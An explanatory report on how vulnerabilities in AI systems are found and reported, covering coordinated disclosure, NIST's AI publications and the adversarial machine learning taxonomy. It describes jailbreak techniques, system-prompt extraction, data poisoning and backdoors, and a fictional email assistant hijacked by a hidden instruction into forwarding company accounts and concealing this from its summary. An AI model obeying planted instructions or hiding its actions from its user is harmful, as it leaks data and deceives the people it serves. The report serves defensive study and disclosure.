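# Finding and reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems: guidance from NIST and other standards bodies

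## How software vulnerabilities are reported, and what NIST has published for AI

A vulnerability in a computer system is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether that policy is written or assumed. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if one customer can read another customer's orders. Over several decades, software makers, independent researchers and public bodies have developed a routine for handling vulnerabilities, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the problem, and the public learns of it once a fix is ready.

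AI systems have vulnerabilities too, especially products that use a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from vast amounts of existing text. Many of these vulnerabilities don't fit well into the routine for reporting vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, has issued about a dozen documents relevant to these vulnerabilities since January 2024. The documents are hard to follow without some knowledge of that routine.

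### One bug, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher notices that version 4.2 of a PDF viewer crashes when it opens a file with an oversized font table. She finds that the program copies the table into memory without checking its length. She then builds a file that exploits this mistake to run a command on the victim's computer, and it works every time. In vulnerability disclosure, she is called the finder.

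She writes a report with the version number, the steps to follow and the file, and sends it to the address on the vendor's security page. The vendor's security team acknowledges the report, confirms it by opening the file on a test machine and getting the same result, and traces the crash to one function. Its engineers then check older releases and find the same function in every version from 3.0 onwards.

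If the vendor does not answer, or the faulty code belongs to a library that many other products also contain, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known in the United States is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff pass the report to the vendors concerned and help everyone agree on a publication date. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes a "reasonable rhythm" in which most researchers give the vendor some time to fix a bug before they publish. The length of that wait is a matter of convention. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, and many researchers allow 90.

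Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, gives each vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2026-12345, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign these identifiers, each within a defined scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first opportunity to assign one. Research groups, national response teams and bug bounty companies can also be CNAs, and the non-profit MITRE, which is also the programme's secretariat, acts as a CNA of last resort. A CNA can assign the identifier while the bug is still secret, so that every document about it uses the same identifier on the day of publication.

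Next, the vendor or the CNA usually rates the bug's severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses the answers to a fixed set of questions to calculate a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can exploit the bug over a network, whether the victim has to do something, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or break. The PDF bug works only if the victim opens a file, but it then lets the attacker read, alter or break a great deal. Under CVSS version 3.1, it would typically score 7.8, which is in the "high" band.

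The patch is a few lines of code that check the length of the table before copying it. The vendor ships it as version 4.3, with a public advisory that lists the affected versions and tells customers what to install. The CNA publishes the CVE record, ideally at the same time. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then takes in the record. NIST's analysts can add a severity score, a machine-readable list of affected products and a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities. Scanning tools compare this data with the software an organisation has installed. When an administrator sees a match and installs version 4.3, the organisation's copy is fixed.

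The CVE Program's rules do not require this sequence or any particular disclosure policy, and some CNAs take no direct part in disclosure. The rules do list elements that disclosure policies usually share, including a reasonable attempt to notify the supplier, an embargo while the supplier prepares a fix, and an agreed date for disclosing the vulnerability publicly.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish two standards with more detailed instructions. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018 edition) covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders. The vendor should give people a way to send reports, acknowledge the reports it receives, keep the finder informed and publish advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the vendor's internal work between report and advisory, in which staff verify the problem, look for its cause, and develop,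 test and release a remedy. In May 2023, NIST published SP 800-216 for US federal agencies, which receive reports about their own websites and systems. It recommends that agencies set up offices to handle these reports and that a central body coordinate them across the government. Congress had asked for such guidelines in a 2020 law on the security of connected devices, and had told NIST to align them with the ISO standards as far as it could.

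### The assumptions behind the routine

The PDF bug is an easy case because it has several properties that people who handle vulnerabilities seldom need to mention.

- The fault is a discrete defect in code. The missing check sits in one function. When CNAs decide whether they have one vulnerability or two, they should consider whether each is "independently fixable", a test that makes sense only if there is a particular thing to fix.
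- The failure is repeatable. The same file breaks the same version every time, so the vendor can confirm the report in an afternoon and later confirm the patch in the same way.
- The product has a known version. The advisory, the CVE record and the scanner all depend on a statement such as "3.0 to 4.2".
- A patch removes the defect. After the update, the attack no longer works, and neither do small variations on it.
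- One vendor is responsible. The finder knows where to write, and the recipient has both the source code and the power to change it.

Each of these assumptions has exceptions even in ordinary software. A flawed library can appear in hundreds of products, each from a different company. A website has no version number that a customer could look up. CERT/CC points out that many connected household devices cannot be updated at all, or only with great effort. In such cases, though, usually only one or two of the assumptions fail, and coordinators have had years to learn how to work around them.

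### An assistant that reads email

All five are in doubt in the following fictional example. A small company sells businesses an email assistant built on a language model that it pays a larger developer to access. NIST calls the larger developer the model producer, the small company the system producer, and a business that buys the assistant for its staff the acquirer. The assistant can use a user's account only to read the inbox and send messages.

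A stranger sends a user an ordinary-looking enquiry by email. The email also contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the latest message from the accounts department to an outside address and leave this out of its summary. The user doesn't see the instruction and asks her assistant to summarise her new mail. The software puts her request and the text of every new email into the model's input, where both are simply text, and the model produces a summary along with a command to send the message. The software then sends the company's accounts to the outside address without the user having clicked on anything.

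This is indirect prompt injection, in which a language model follows an attacker's instructions contained in material it reads rather than in the user's input. It meets the definition of a vulnerability because the user and her employer assumed that only she could decide what left her mailbox. A finder who wanted to report it would still have difficulty at almost every step.

Unlike the PDF viewer, the email assistant has no faulty line of code. The functions that fetch and send mail work correctly, and the failure arises between them, from what the model learned in training. Language models usually choose their words with an element of chance, so the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The model producer may have changed the model without changing the product name, so the version the finder tested may no longer exist. Further training or a filter may make the attack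 succeed less often without ruling it out, and a reworded email might get through where the original fails. The company could stop this attack for certain by removing the assistant's ability to send messages, but that would take away much of what customers paid for. It also isn't obvious whether the finder should write to the model producer, the system producer or the business that switched on the sending feature.

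CERT/CC's analysts have met the same difficulties in practice. They write that in conversations with AI developers it is often unclear what anyone expects of a disclosure policy, or "what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean in that context". They add that even the people who created an AI system may not understand its inner workings, that developers include third-party models they can't readily inspect, and that a product that depends on one particular model may be hard to update. Scanners depend on databases such as CVE and the NVD, which the analysts consider heavily biased towards the conventional operating systems these databases have always tracked. The analysts also report that new vendors are often surprised to receive a vulnerability report at all, and go through something like the stages of grief.

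The list began as a study of connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC later extended it to AI. It records the impressions of experienced coordinators and contains no counts of cases, so it is good evidence that the problems occur but weaker evidence of how often.

### NIST's AI security publications, 2024 to 2026

NIST's response has come in pieces, from different parts of the agency and under several numbering schemes. In order of date, the main ones are these:

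- 4 January 2024: NIST released AI 100-2, a taxonomy that names and sorts the attacks on AI systems.
- 26 July 2024: SP 800-218A, which extends NIST's framework for secure software development to AI models.
- 26 July 2024: AI 600-1, a profile of the risks of generative AI.
- 26 July 2024: the first public draft of AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models.
- 26 July 2024: Dioptra, free software for testing models against attacks.
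- January 2025: the second public draft of AI 800-1.
- March 2025: AI 100-2e2025, a revised edition of the attack taxonomy.
- December 2025: a preliminary draft of IR 8596, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.
- Early 2026: AI 800-3, on the statistics of language model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after their release.
- Autumn 2026: key practices from NIST's AI centre for handling incidents (events that have already caused harm, loss or a policy violation) while developers train and evaluate models.
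- 2 November 2026: IR 8621, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people.
- 9 November 2026: NIST (2026) released draft SP 2400-102e2026, a new edition of the taxonomy with a focus on AI agents, for comment until 18 December.
- 24 November 2026: draft SP 2400-801, on how much AI adds to what a person can do, which NIST opened for comment until 22 February 2027 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

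Anyone relying on one of these documents should first check its status. SP 800-218A and AI 600-1 are final. The November 2026 taxonomy is still a draft, and NIST may change its definitions or categories in response to comments. The 2025 edition is the latest final version of the taxonomy.

The email assistant is what the newest taxonomy calls an agent, an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf. NIST's AI centre, which had already published work on agents, launched a standards initiative for them in February 2026. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists research into the security and identity of agents as one of the initiative's three pillars, alongside industry standards and open-source protocols.

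The listed documents cover classifying attacks, development, testing and incidents, but none is mainly about how an outsider should report a vulnerability in an AI system and what the recipient should then do. For that, people still depend largely on the ISO standards, SP 800-216 and the CVE rules, which rely on assumptions that do not hold for the email assistant.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

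The four releases of July 2024 all originated in Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an unofficial copy of the US Code, lists the order in the notes to the federal statute on AI. The order required NIST to write companions for generative AI to two existing frameworks, one on secure software development and one on AI risk. NIST published these as SP 800-218A and AI 600-1. The order also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of the most powerful models, which led to AI 800-1, and for help with test environments, for which NIST offered Dioptra. The attack taxonomy has a separate origin, since NIST had circulated a draft of it in March 2023, months before the order.

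President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, directing officials to review everything the government had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. This had a limited effect on people using NIST's guidance, because a NIST publication does not lapse when the order that prompted it does, and none of the July 2024 documents had drawn any power over companies from the order. The revocation did end the instruction to carry the work further. It also ended the order's one real demand on private developers, which was that those training the most powerful models report their security measures and test results to the government.

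The revocation also left NIST's AI centre, which the Department of Commerce had set up as the US AI Safety Institute, without its original mandate. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the later work was done in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which NIST gives as the reason for its report on incident management.

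Under both administrations the guidance has been voluntary for private firms. NIST does not regulate this field and cannot fine a company for ignoring SP 800-218A. Its publications bind a firm only when someone else makes them binding, for instance when a customer writes one into a contract or a legislature refers to one in a statute. The AI centre's work with companies is also voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include helping industry to develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers, under which it tests their systems for risks to national security.

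### From "AI" to "SI"

That last title reflects a change in terminology that can confuse anyone looking for these documents. Since autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's centre, which was called CAISI for little more than a year, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

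*Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that Trump announced on 22 September 2026, the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly, that official documents would use a new term for AI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued at the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his social media followers to choose between two alternatives. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, so suppliers do not need to amend existing contracts that refer to "AI".

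The order, as quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, defines super intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The email assistant is therefore an "SI system" in NIST's draft taxonomy, and so is much simpler software, such as a spam filter. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and readers who assume that meaning will badly misjudge the draft's scope. The definition may still change, because the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

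NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST last edited the page on 30 September, the day after the order, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Giella found similar mixtures of old and new terms at the State Department and the Department of Energy, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for federal guidance therefore has to try both terms. Document numbers can change too. The attack taxonomy was AI 100-2 in its first two editions and is SP 2400-102 in the third, so a search for the old number may miss the new draft.

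## What to look for: NIST's classes of attack on AI systems

NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines each class of attack and reviews the known defences. Its latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers only attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. It excludes attacks that would work on any software, such as server break-ins, which conventional security taxonomies cover. It also excludes faults that need no attacker, such as an inaccurate summary. Someone who tests the email assistant against every class in the taxonomy still has to check it for ordinary bugs.

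### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

The taxonomy has five dimensions. One is the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces new content, as the language model in the email assistant does. Another is the stage of the life cycle, since an attacker can interfere during training or once the model is in use.

An attacker may aim for an availability breakdown, in which legitimate users lose timely access to the system; an integrity violation, in which the system produces what the attacker wants instead of its intended output; or a privacy compromise, in which restricted information leaks. These are the three classic concerns of computer security, except that AI security researchers say "privacy" where security staff say "confidentiality", so stealing a company's model counts as a privacy attack. With generative AI,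 an attacker may also aim for misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

Capabilities are what an attacker can control or reach, such as the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or its inputs. Many attackers have only query access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs as any customer can. With generative systems, an attacker may also have resource control, the ability to alter a document, web page or email that the model will read. The last dimension is knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a black-box attack almost nothing. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker, but black-box attacks are more practical.

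The attack on the email assistant happens at the deployment stage of a generative system, and its goal is a privacy compromise. The attacker needs resource control, in this case the ability to send an email, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. If a report describes a finding in these terms, the recipient learns who could carry out the attack, which is often more useful than knowing the attack's name.

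These are the main classes, with their identifiers from the index in the 2025 edition:

| Class | Identifier | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it | Control of the input |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Adds or changes training examples | Control of part of the training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Makes the model behave in a chosen way whenever a trigger appears | Control of part of the training data, and usually of later inputs |
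| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026, .051 | Tampers with the model directly | Control of the model's parameters |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Usually query access |
| Data reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | Recovers the content of training data | Access to the model or to statistics drawn from the data |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Works out a model's architecture or parameters | Query access |
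| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Submits text that overrides the instructions of a more trusted party | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Plants such text in material the model will read | Resource control |
| Supply-chain attack | NISTAML.05 | Passes a tampered model or component to other developers | Control of something that others build on |

### Evasion

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input from one region into another. Researchers demonstrated this on simple spam filters in 2004, and around 2013 two groups independently showed how to calculate such changes for neural networks and other models.

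Their methods rely on the gradient, which developers also use in training. In training, the gradient shows how to adjust the model's parameters so that its error on an example shrinks. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead calculate how to adjust the example so that the error grows. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the model's error. For each pixel, the sign term is +1 if brightening that pixel raises the error and −1 if darkening it does. No pixel changes by more than ε, so a person may not notice the difference, but thousands of these small changes all push the error up. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many such steps and brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original after each one.

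An attacker who cannot see inside the model can estimate the gradient by sending it slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real target. This often works because models trained for similar tasks tend to have similar decision boundaries.

The changes can also work in the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs, and Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that misled facial recognition. Criminals seem to use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial phishing detector had been unsure and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without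 using gradients. Testing only with sophisticated mathematical attacks could therefore miss the methods that real attackers use.

The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a filter that blocks a forbidden word but lets through a variant spelling. A programmer can fix the filter by adding the variant to its list, but an image classifier has no such list. The altered image is also a valid input, so the error can't be traced to a missing check. One explanation for the error is that the model relies on patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't perceive.

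### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. The simplest method is label flipping, such as submitting spam marked as legitimate mail. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can contribute examples but someone else labels them, as when antivirus companies collect suspicious files from the public. This is harder to carry out than label flipping but more realistic.

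Some poisoning makes the whole model worse, which developers can usually detect from a drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs and barely affects overall accuracy. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and relabeling them as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

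Poisoning attacks work because a model in training learns patterns that reduce its error, whether they occur naturally or an attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. In ordinary software, a reviewer who finds malicious code in the source can read it to see what it does, but the effect of poisoned data is spread across a model's parameters, where no one can read it that way.

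Poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs access to the training process, but there are documented cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it down in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both developers kept updating their systems with material from the public.

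Attackers have another way to poison large language models because developers train them on text from vast numbers of websites. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace its pages. A publisher can guard against this by releasing a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the content does. The hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher computed it.

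### How many poisoned documents are enough

People who assess the risk of data poisoning used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would offer protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got proportionately more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

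Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a string of random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise work normally. The backdoor did not form reliably with 100 documents, but it formed with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

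This is strong evidence against the percentage assumption, at least within the range tested. The experiment covered only models that are small by 2026 standards and a backdoor that produces gibberish, which does little harm. It doesn't show whether the number stays constant for much larger models, or for behaviour that is harder to teach, such as writing insecure code on cue.

Even so, the finding makes spot checks look weak. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter would do better against random tokens, which are easy to recognise, but an attacker who wanted the model to produce something other than gibberish could write documents that looked normal. Vassilev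 and colleagues note that existing methods for cleaning data work best when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, but this attack needs only a tiny fraction.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) report experiments on small models in which poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data. The contrast may teach the model when to misbehave and when not to. Whatever the cause, adding clean data is not a safe way to weaken suspected poison.

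It also means that an inspector can't clear a batch of data by examining it on its own. One of the older cleaning methods in the taxonomy tests training samples one at a time and discards any that lower the model's accuracy. Poisoned data that has no effect until it is combined with other data could pass such a test. A developer who buys data from several suppliers would have to examine the final mixture and then test the trained model, and might still not find the trigger.

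### Attacks on privacy

Suppose the company behind the email assistant fine-tunes the model on its customers' messages. A person who can only send the assistant questions might be able to learn something about those messages through several kinds of attack.

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so the error tends to be lower on them than on similar examples the model has not seen. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. More elaborate versions train imitation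 models, some with the record and some without, to learn how the two groups differ.

Data reconstruction recovers the content itself. Dinur and Nissim first showed how to rebuild individual records from published statistics. Attacks on language models can often be more direct, since a model that has memorised a passage may complete it when given the opening words. The more the attacker already has, the more they can extract, and larger models are more prone to reproducing text exactly. Researchers obtained details such as email addresses from some models at rates above 8 per cent, although the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong person. Testers therefore need to check that apparent leaks of personal data are real.

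In model extraction, an attacker sends carefully chosen inputs to a model and uses the outputs to work out its parameters or train a copy that performs similarly. Theoretical results suggest that extracting a full copy is generally infeasible, but partial extraction works on commercial systems. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of several production language models, as well as the previously undisclosed width of their internal representations. Model extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker with a good copy can develop white-box attacks on it.

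The closest ordinary weakness is a side channel, where an attacker works out a secret from something like the time a program takes to respond. Most of these attacks involve no unauthorised access, and each answer may be harmless by itself. The usual signs of a data breach, such as a stolen password or a strange login, don't appear.

Developers can limit leaks of training data, though not model extraction, with differential privacy. This technique adds noise so that no single record can affect the result very much. In its basic form, it guarantees that

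Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, where M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. A small ε means that an observer can hardly tell whether the record was there. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may be far lower, because the guarantee covers the worst case, but anyone who is told that a model is differentially private should ask for the value of ε and for the results of an attempted attack.

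### Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks

In what Vassilev and colleagues call a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the user. They count a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on a model's output. A user may also try to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer uses to set up a product. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60 per cent of these prompts. If the model can operate tools, a user might make it run commands on a database that the user isn't allowed to access.

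Most jailbreaks written by hand exploit one of two features of training. First, a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and the two can conflict. An attacker might tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing, forbid it from using the usual words of refusal, or ask it to play a character who has no rules. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. The model may understand a request in a cipher or a less common language that its safety training didn't cover.

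Automated methods need less ingenuity. Some search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with almost any request, and strings found using a model with public parameters often work on closed models too. Others use one language model to write attacks on a second and a third to judge the results. In the Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with innocent questions and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns, so a filter that examines each message separately may find nothing to block.

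A jailbreak has no close equivalent in ordinary software because it breaks a rule about content. A PDF viewer, for example, has no rules about which documents it will display. An attack that makes a model misuse its tools is more familiar because it resembles a user gaining privileges that the administrator never granted.

### Indirect prompt injection

The attack on the email assistant belongs to this class. The 2025 edition includes almost the same case, in which a model built into an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. The person harmed is usually the user.

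This happens because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. A poorly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, for example in a search box. If the visitor types part of a command, the database carries it out. The email assistant similarly combines the user's request and a stranger's email in one input.

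The two problems have the same cause, but the fix for databases doesn't work for language models. If a database receives the command and the visitor's text separately, it never treats the text as a command. Programmers who always use this method eliminate the problem. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text. Developers can put markers around that text or train the model to give it less weight, but whether the model follows an instruction in an email still depends on learned behaviour.

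Forwarding the accounts is only one of the things the stranger could have attempted:

- The email could have told the assistant to carry out a long, pointless task before answering, or to swap letters in its output for lookalike characters that break the next piece of software. Both are attacks on availability.
- It could have made the assistant leave a supplier's warning out of its summary or recommend a fraudulent website, which would violate integrity.
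- It could have made the assistant display an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's web address. The data leaves as soon as the software requests the image, even if the assistant has no permission to send mail.
- It could have told the assistant to send the same email to everyone in the user's contacts, where other assistants would read it and do likewise. Such an email would spread as a computer worm does.

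A tester therefore has to check everything the model can read and everything its output can trigger. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in white text on a white background, put them on a web page that the visible text directs the model to, or encode them in a form that the model can decode but a person would skip over. In systems that look up documents before answering, one planted document can be enough for an attack to succeed.

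### Supply-chain attacks

The small company in the example uses a supplier's language model, which was trained on text the supplier did not write. An attacker who tampers with a dataset, a model or a plug-in can affect everyone who builds on it, just as an attacker who corrupts a library can in ordinary software.

An attacker might publish a useful free model with a backdoor in it. In experiments, some backdoors have survived further fine-tuning or safety training by a later developer. Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody has yet shown them to be practical.

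Testing only the original model may miss harmful behavior that appears after compression. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, so that it runs on a phone or a cheaper server. Researchers have built language models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when compressed by one of the standard methods. Testing should therefore cover the exact version that the company will run.

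### Changes between editions

NIST published a first draft of this vocabulary in October 2019, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which AI 100-2 later replaced. The first final edition of AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), already treated predictive and generative AI separately, as the 2025 edition does.

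Summaries of the 2024 edition commonly list evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse attacks. "Abuse" meant using indirect prompt injection to turn a system to the attacker's own purposes, such as fraud. The 2025 edition puts much of this under integrity and adds "misuse", which means getting round the owner's restrictions. An "abuse" finding in a report from 2024 is therefore unlikely to be a "misuse" finding in the current sense.

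The 2024 edition also had an entry for deserialization vulnerabilities, in which loading a model file runs hidden code on the user's machine. The 2025 edition has no such entry, presumably because the flaw lies in ordinary software and doesn't depend on what a model has learned. It is still a danger to anyone who downloads models, so a tester who relies on the taxonomy alone could miss a serious vulnerability.

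The index was new in 2025. Vassilev, the lead author, said in conference slides that it would let people refer precisely to attacks and defences and help companies build products that check compliance. An identifier such as NISTAML.015 is closer to a CWE entry than to a CVE entry, although CWE classifies errors in the product and NIST classifies what the attacker does.

An identifier alone may not specify the attack. NISTAML.018, prompt injection, appears under all four goals for generative AI, and jailbreaks have no identifier of their own. If a report cites only NISTAML.018, readers can't tell whether the attacker extracted private data or made the model write something offensive. The email attack fits both NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039, the identifier for compromising connected resources. The index also omits two identifiers that appear in the body of the document, NISTAML.016 and .017.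 Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins. Anyone who uses an identifier should also give the edition and describe the attack in words.

The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, which describes research on their security as "still in its early stages". According to NIST, the November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, keeps a general index and adds a second one for attacks on agents. The second index should suit products like the email assistant, where the damage comes from what the software does with the model's output. Until NIST publishes a final version, the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite. People who have seen an attack that the new index doesn't cover can tell NIST while the draft is open for comment.

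### What the taxonomy does not provide

The taxonomy includes classes of attack because researchers have studied them, not because they are common. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues described quantifying likelihoods as "beyond the scope" of the document. The 2025 edition doesn't estimate them either, and it doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It also doesn't rate severity, so an injected email that spoils a summary can have the same identifier as one that sends out the company's accounts.

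The 2025 edition names some public benchmarks and tools, including AgentDojo, which measures how easily planted text can hijack an agent, and Garak, which probes language models for weaknesses. But it doesn't set out which tests to run, how often to repeat them or what result would be acceptable. It also has no advice on whom to tell about a vulnerability.

In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe defences for each class of attack and are frank about their limits. They refer to a "multitude of powerful attacks" and call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because for many tasks nobody has proved any learning algorithm secure. The record on evasion, the class researchers have studied longest, supports this. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences by designing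 an attack for each. A vendor's claim that its product resists a class of attack is therefore weak evidence unless someone who knew how the defence worked has seriously tried to break it.

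## Preparing the developer: NIST's 2024 secure development profile

NIST's attack taxonomy describes what attackers can do to an AI system. NIST published SP 800-218A to help developers prepare. The document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), recommends ways to protect a model during development, check it before release and deal with vulnerabilities that people find later. A dual-use foundation model is a very large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

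### The framework it extends

SP 800-218A is an addition to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general advice on building software with fewer vulnerabilities. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, set out the current final version in February 2022. It has four groups of practices, each with a two-letter code:

- Prepare the Organisation (PO) covers security requirements, staff roles and training, and the tools and computers that developers use.
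- Protect the Software (PS) covers tampering and unauthorised access.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, coding, review and testing before release.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers finding the vulnerabilities that remain in released software, dealing with them and preventing similar ones.

Each practice consists of one or more tasks. The tasks describe results and leave the choice of tools and methods to the developer.

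NIST calls SP 800-218A a "community profile" of the SSDF, meaning a version of the framework with additions for a particular use. Of its 48 tasks, six are new and 42 come from the SSDF, a few with altered wording. For ten tasks, the column for AI advice contains only "No additions to SSDF 1.1". A developer who reads the profile without the SSDF will find almost nothing on those ten, and Booth and colleagues warn against using it that way.

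### The parts of an entry

Task PO.1.2 shows how an entry works, because it is the only one with all three kinds of AI-specific advice.

- Task: identify and document all the security requirements that the organisation's software must meet, and keep them up to date.
- Priority: high. Booth and colleagues use "high" for tasks that are critically important to the security of AI development compared with the others, "medium" for tasks that directly support it, and "low" for tasks that are useful but generally no more important than most.
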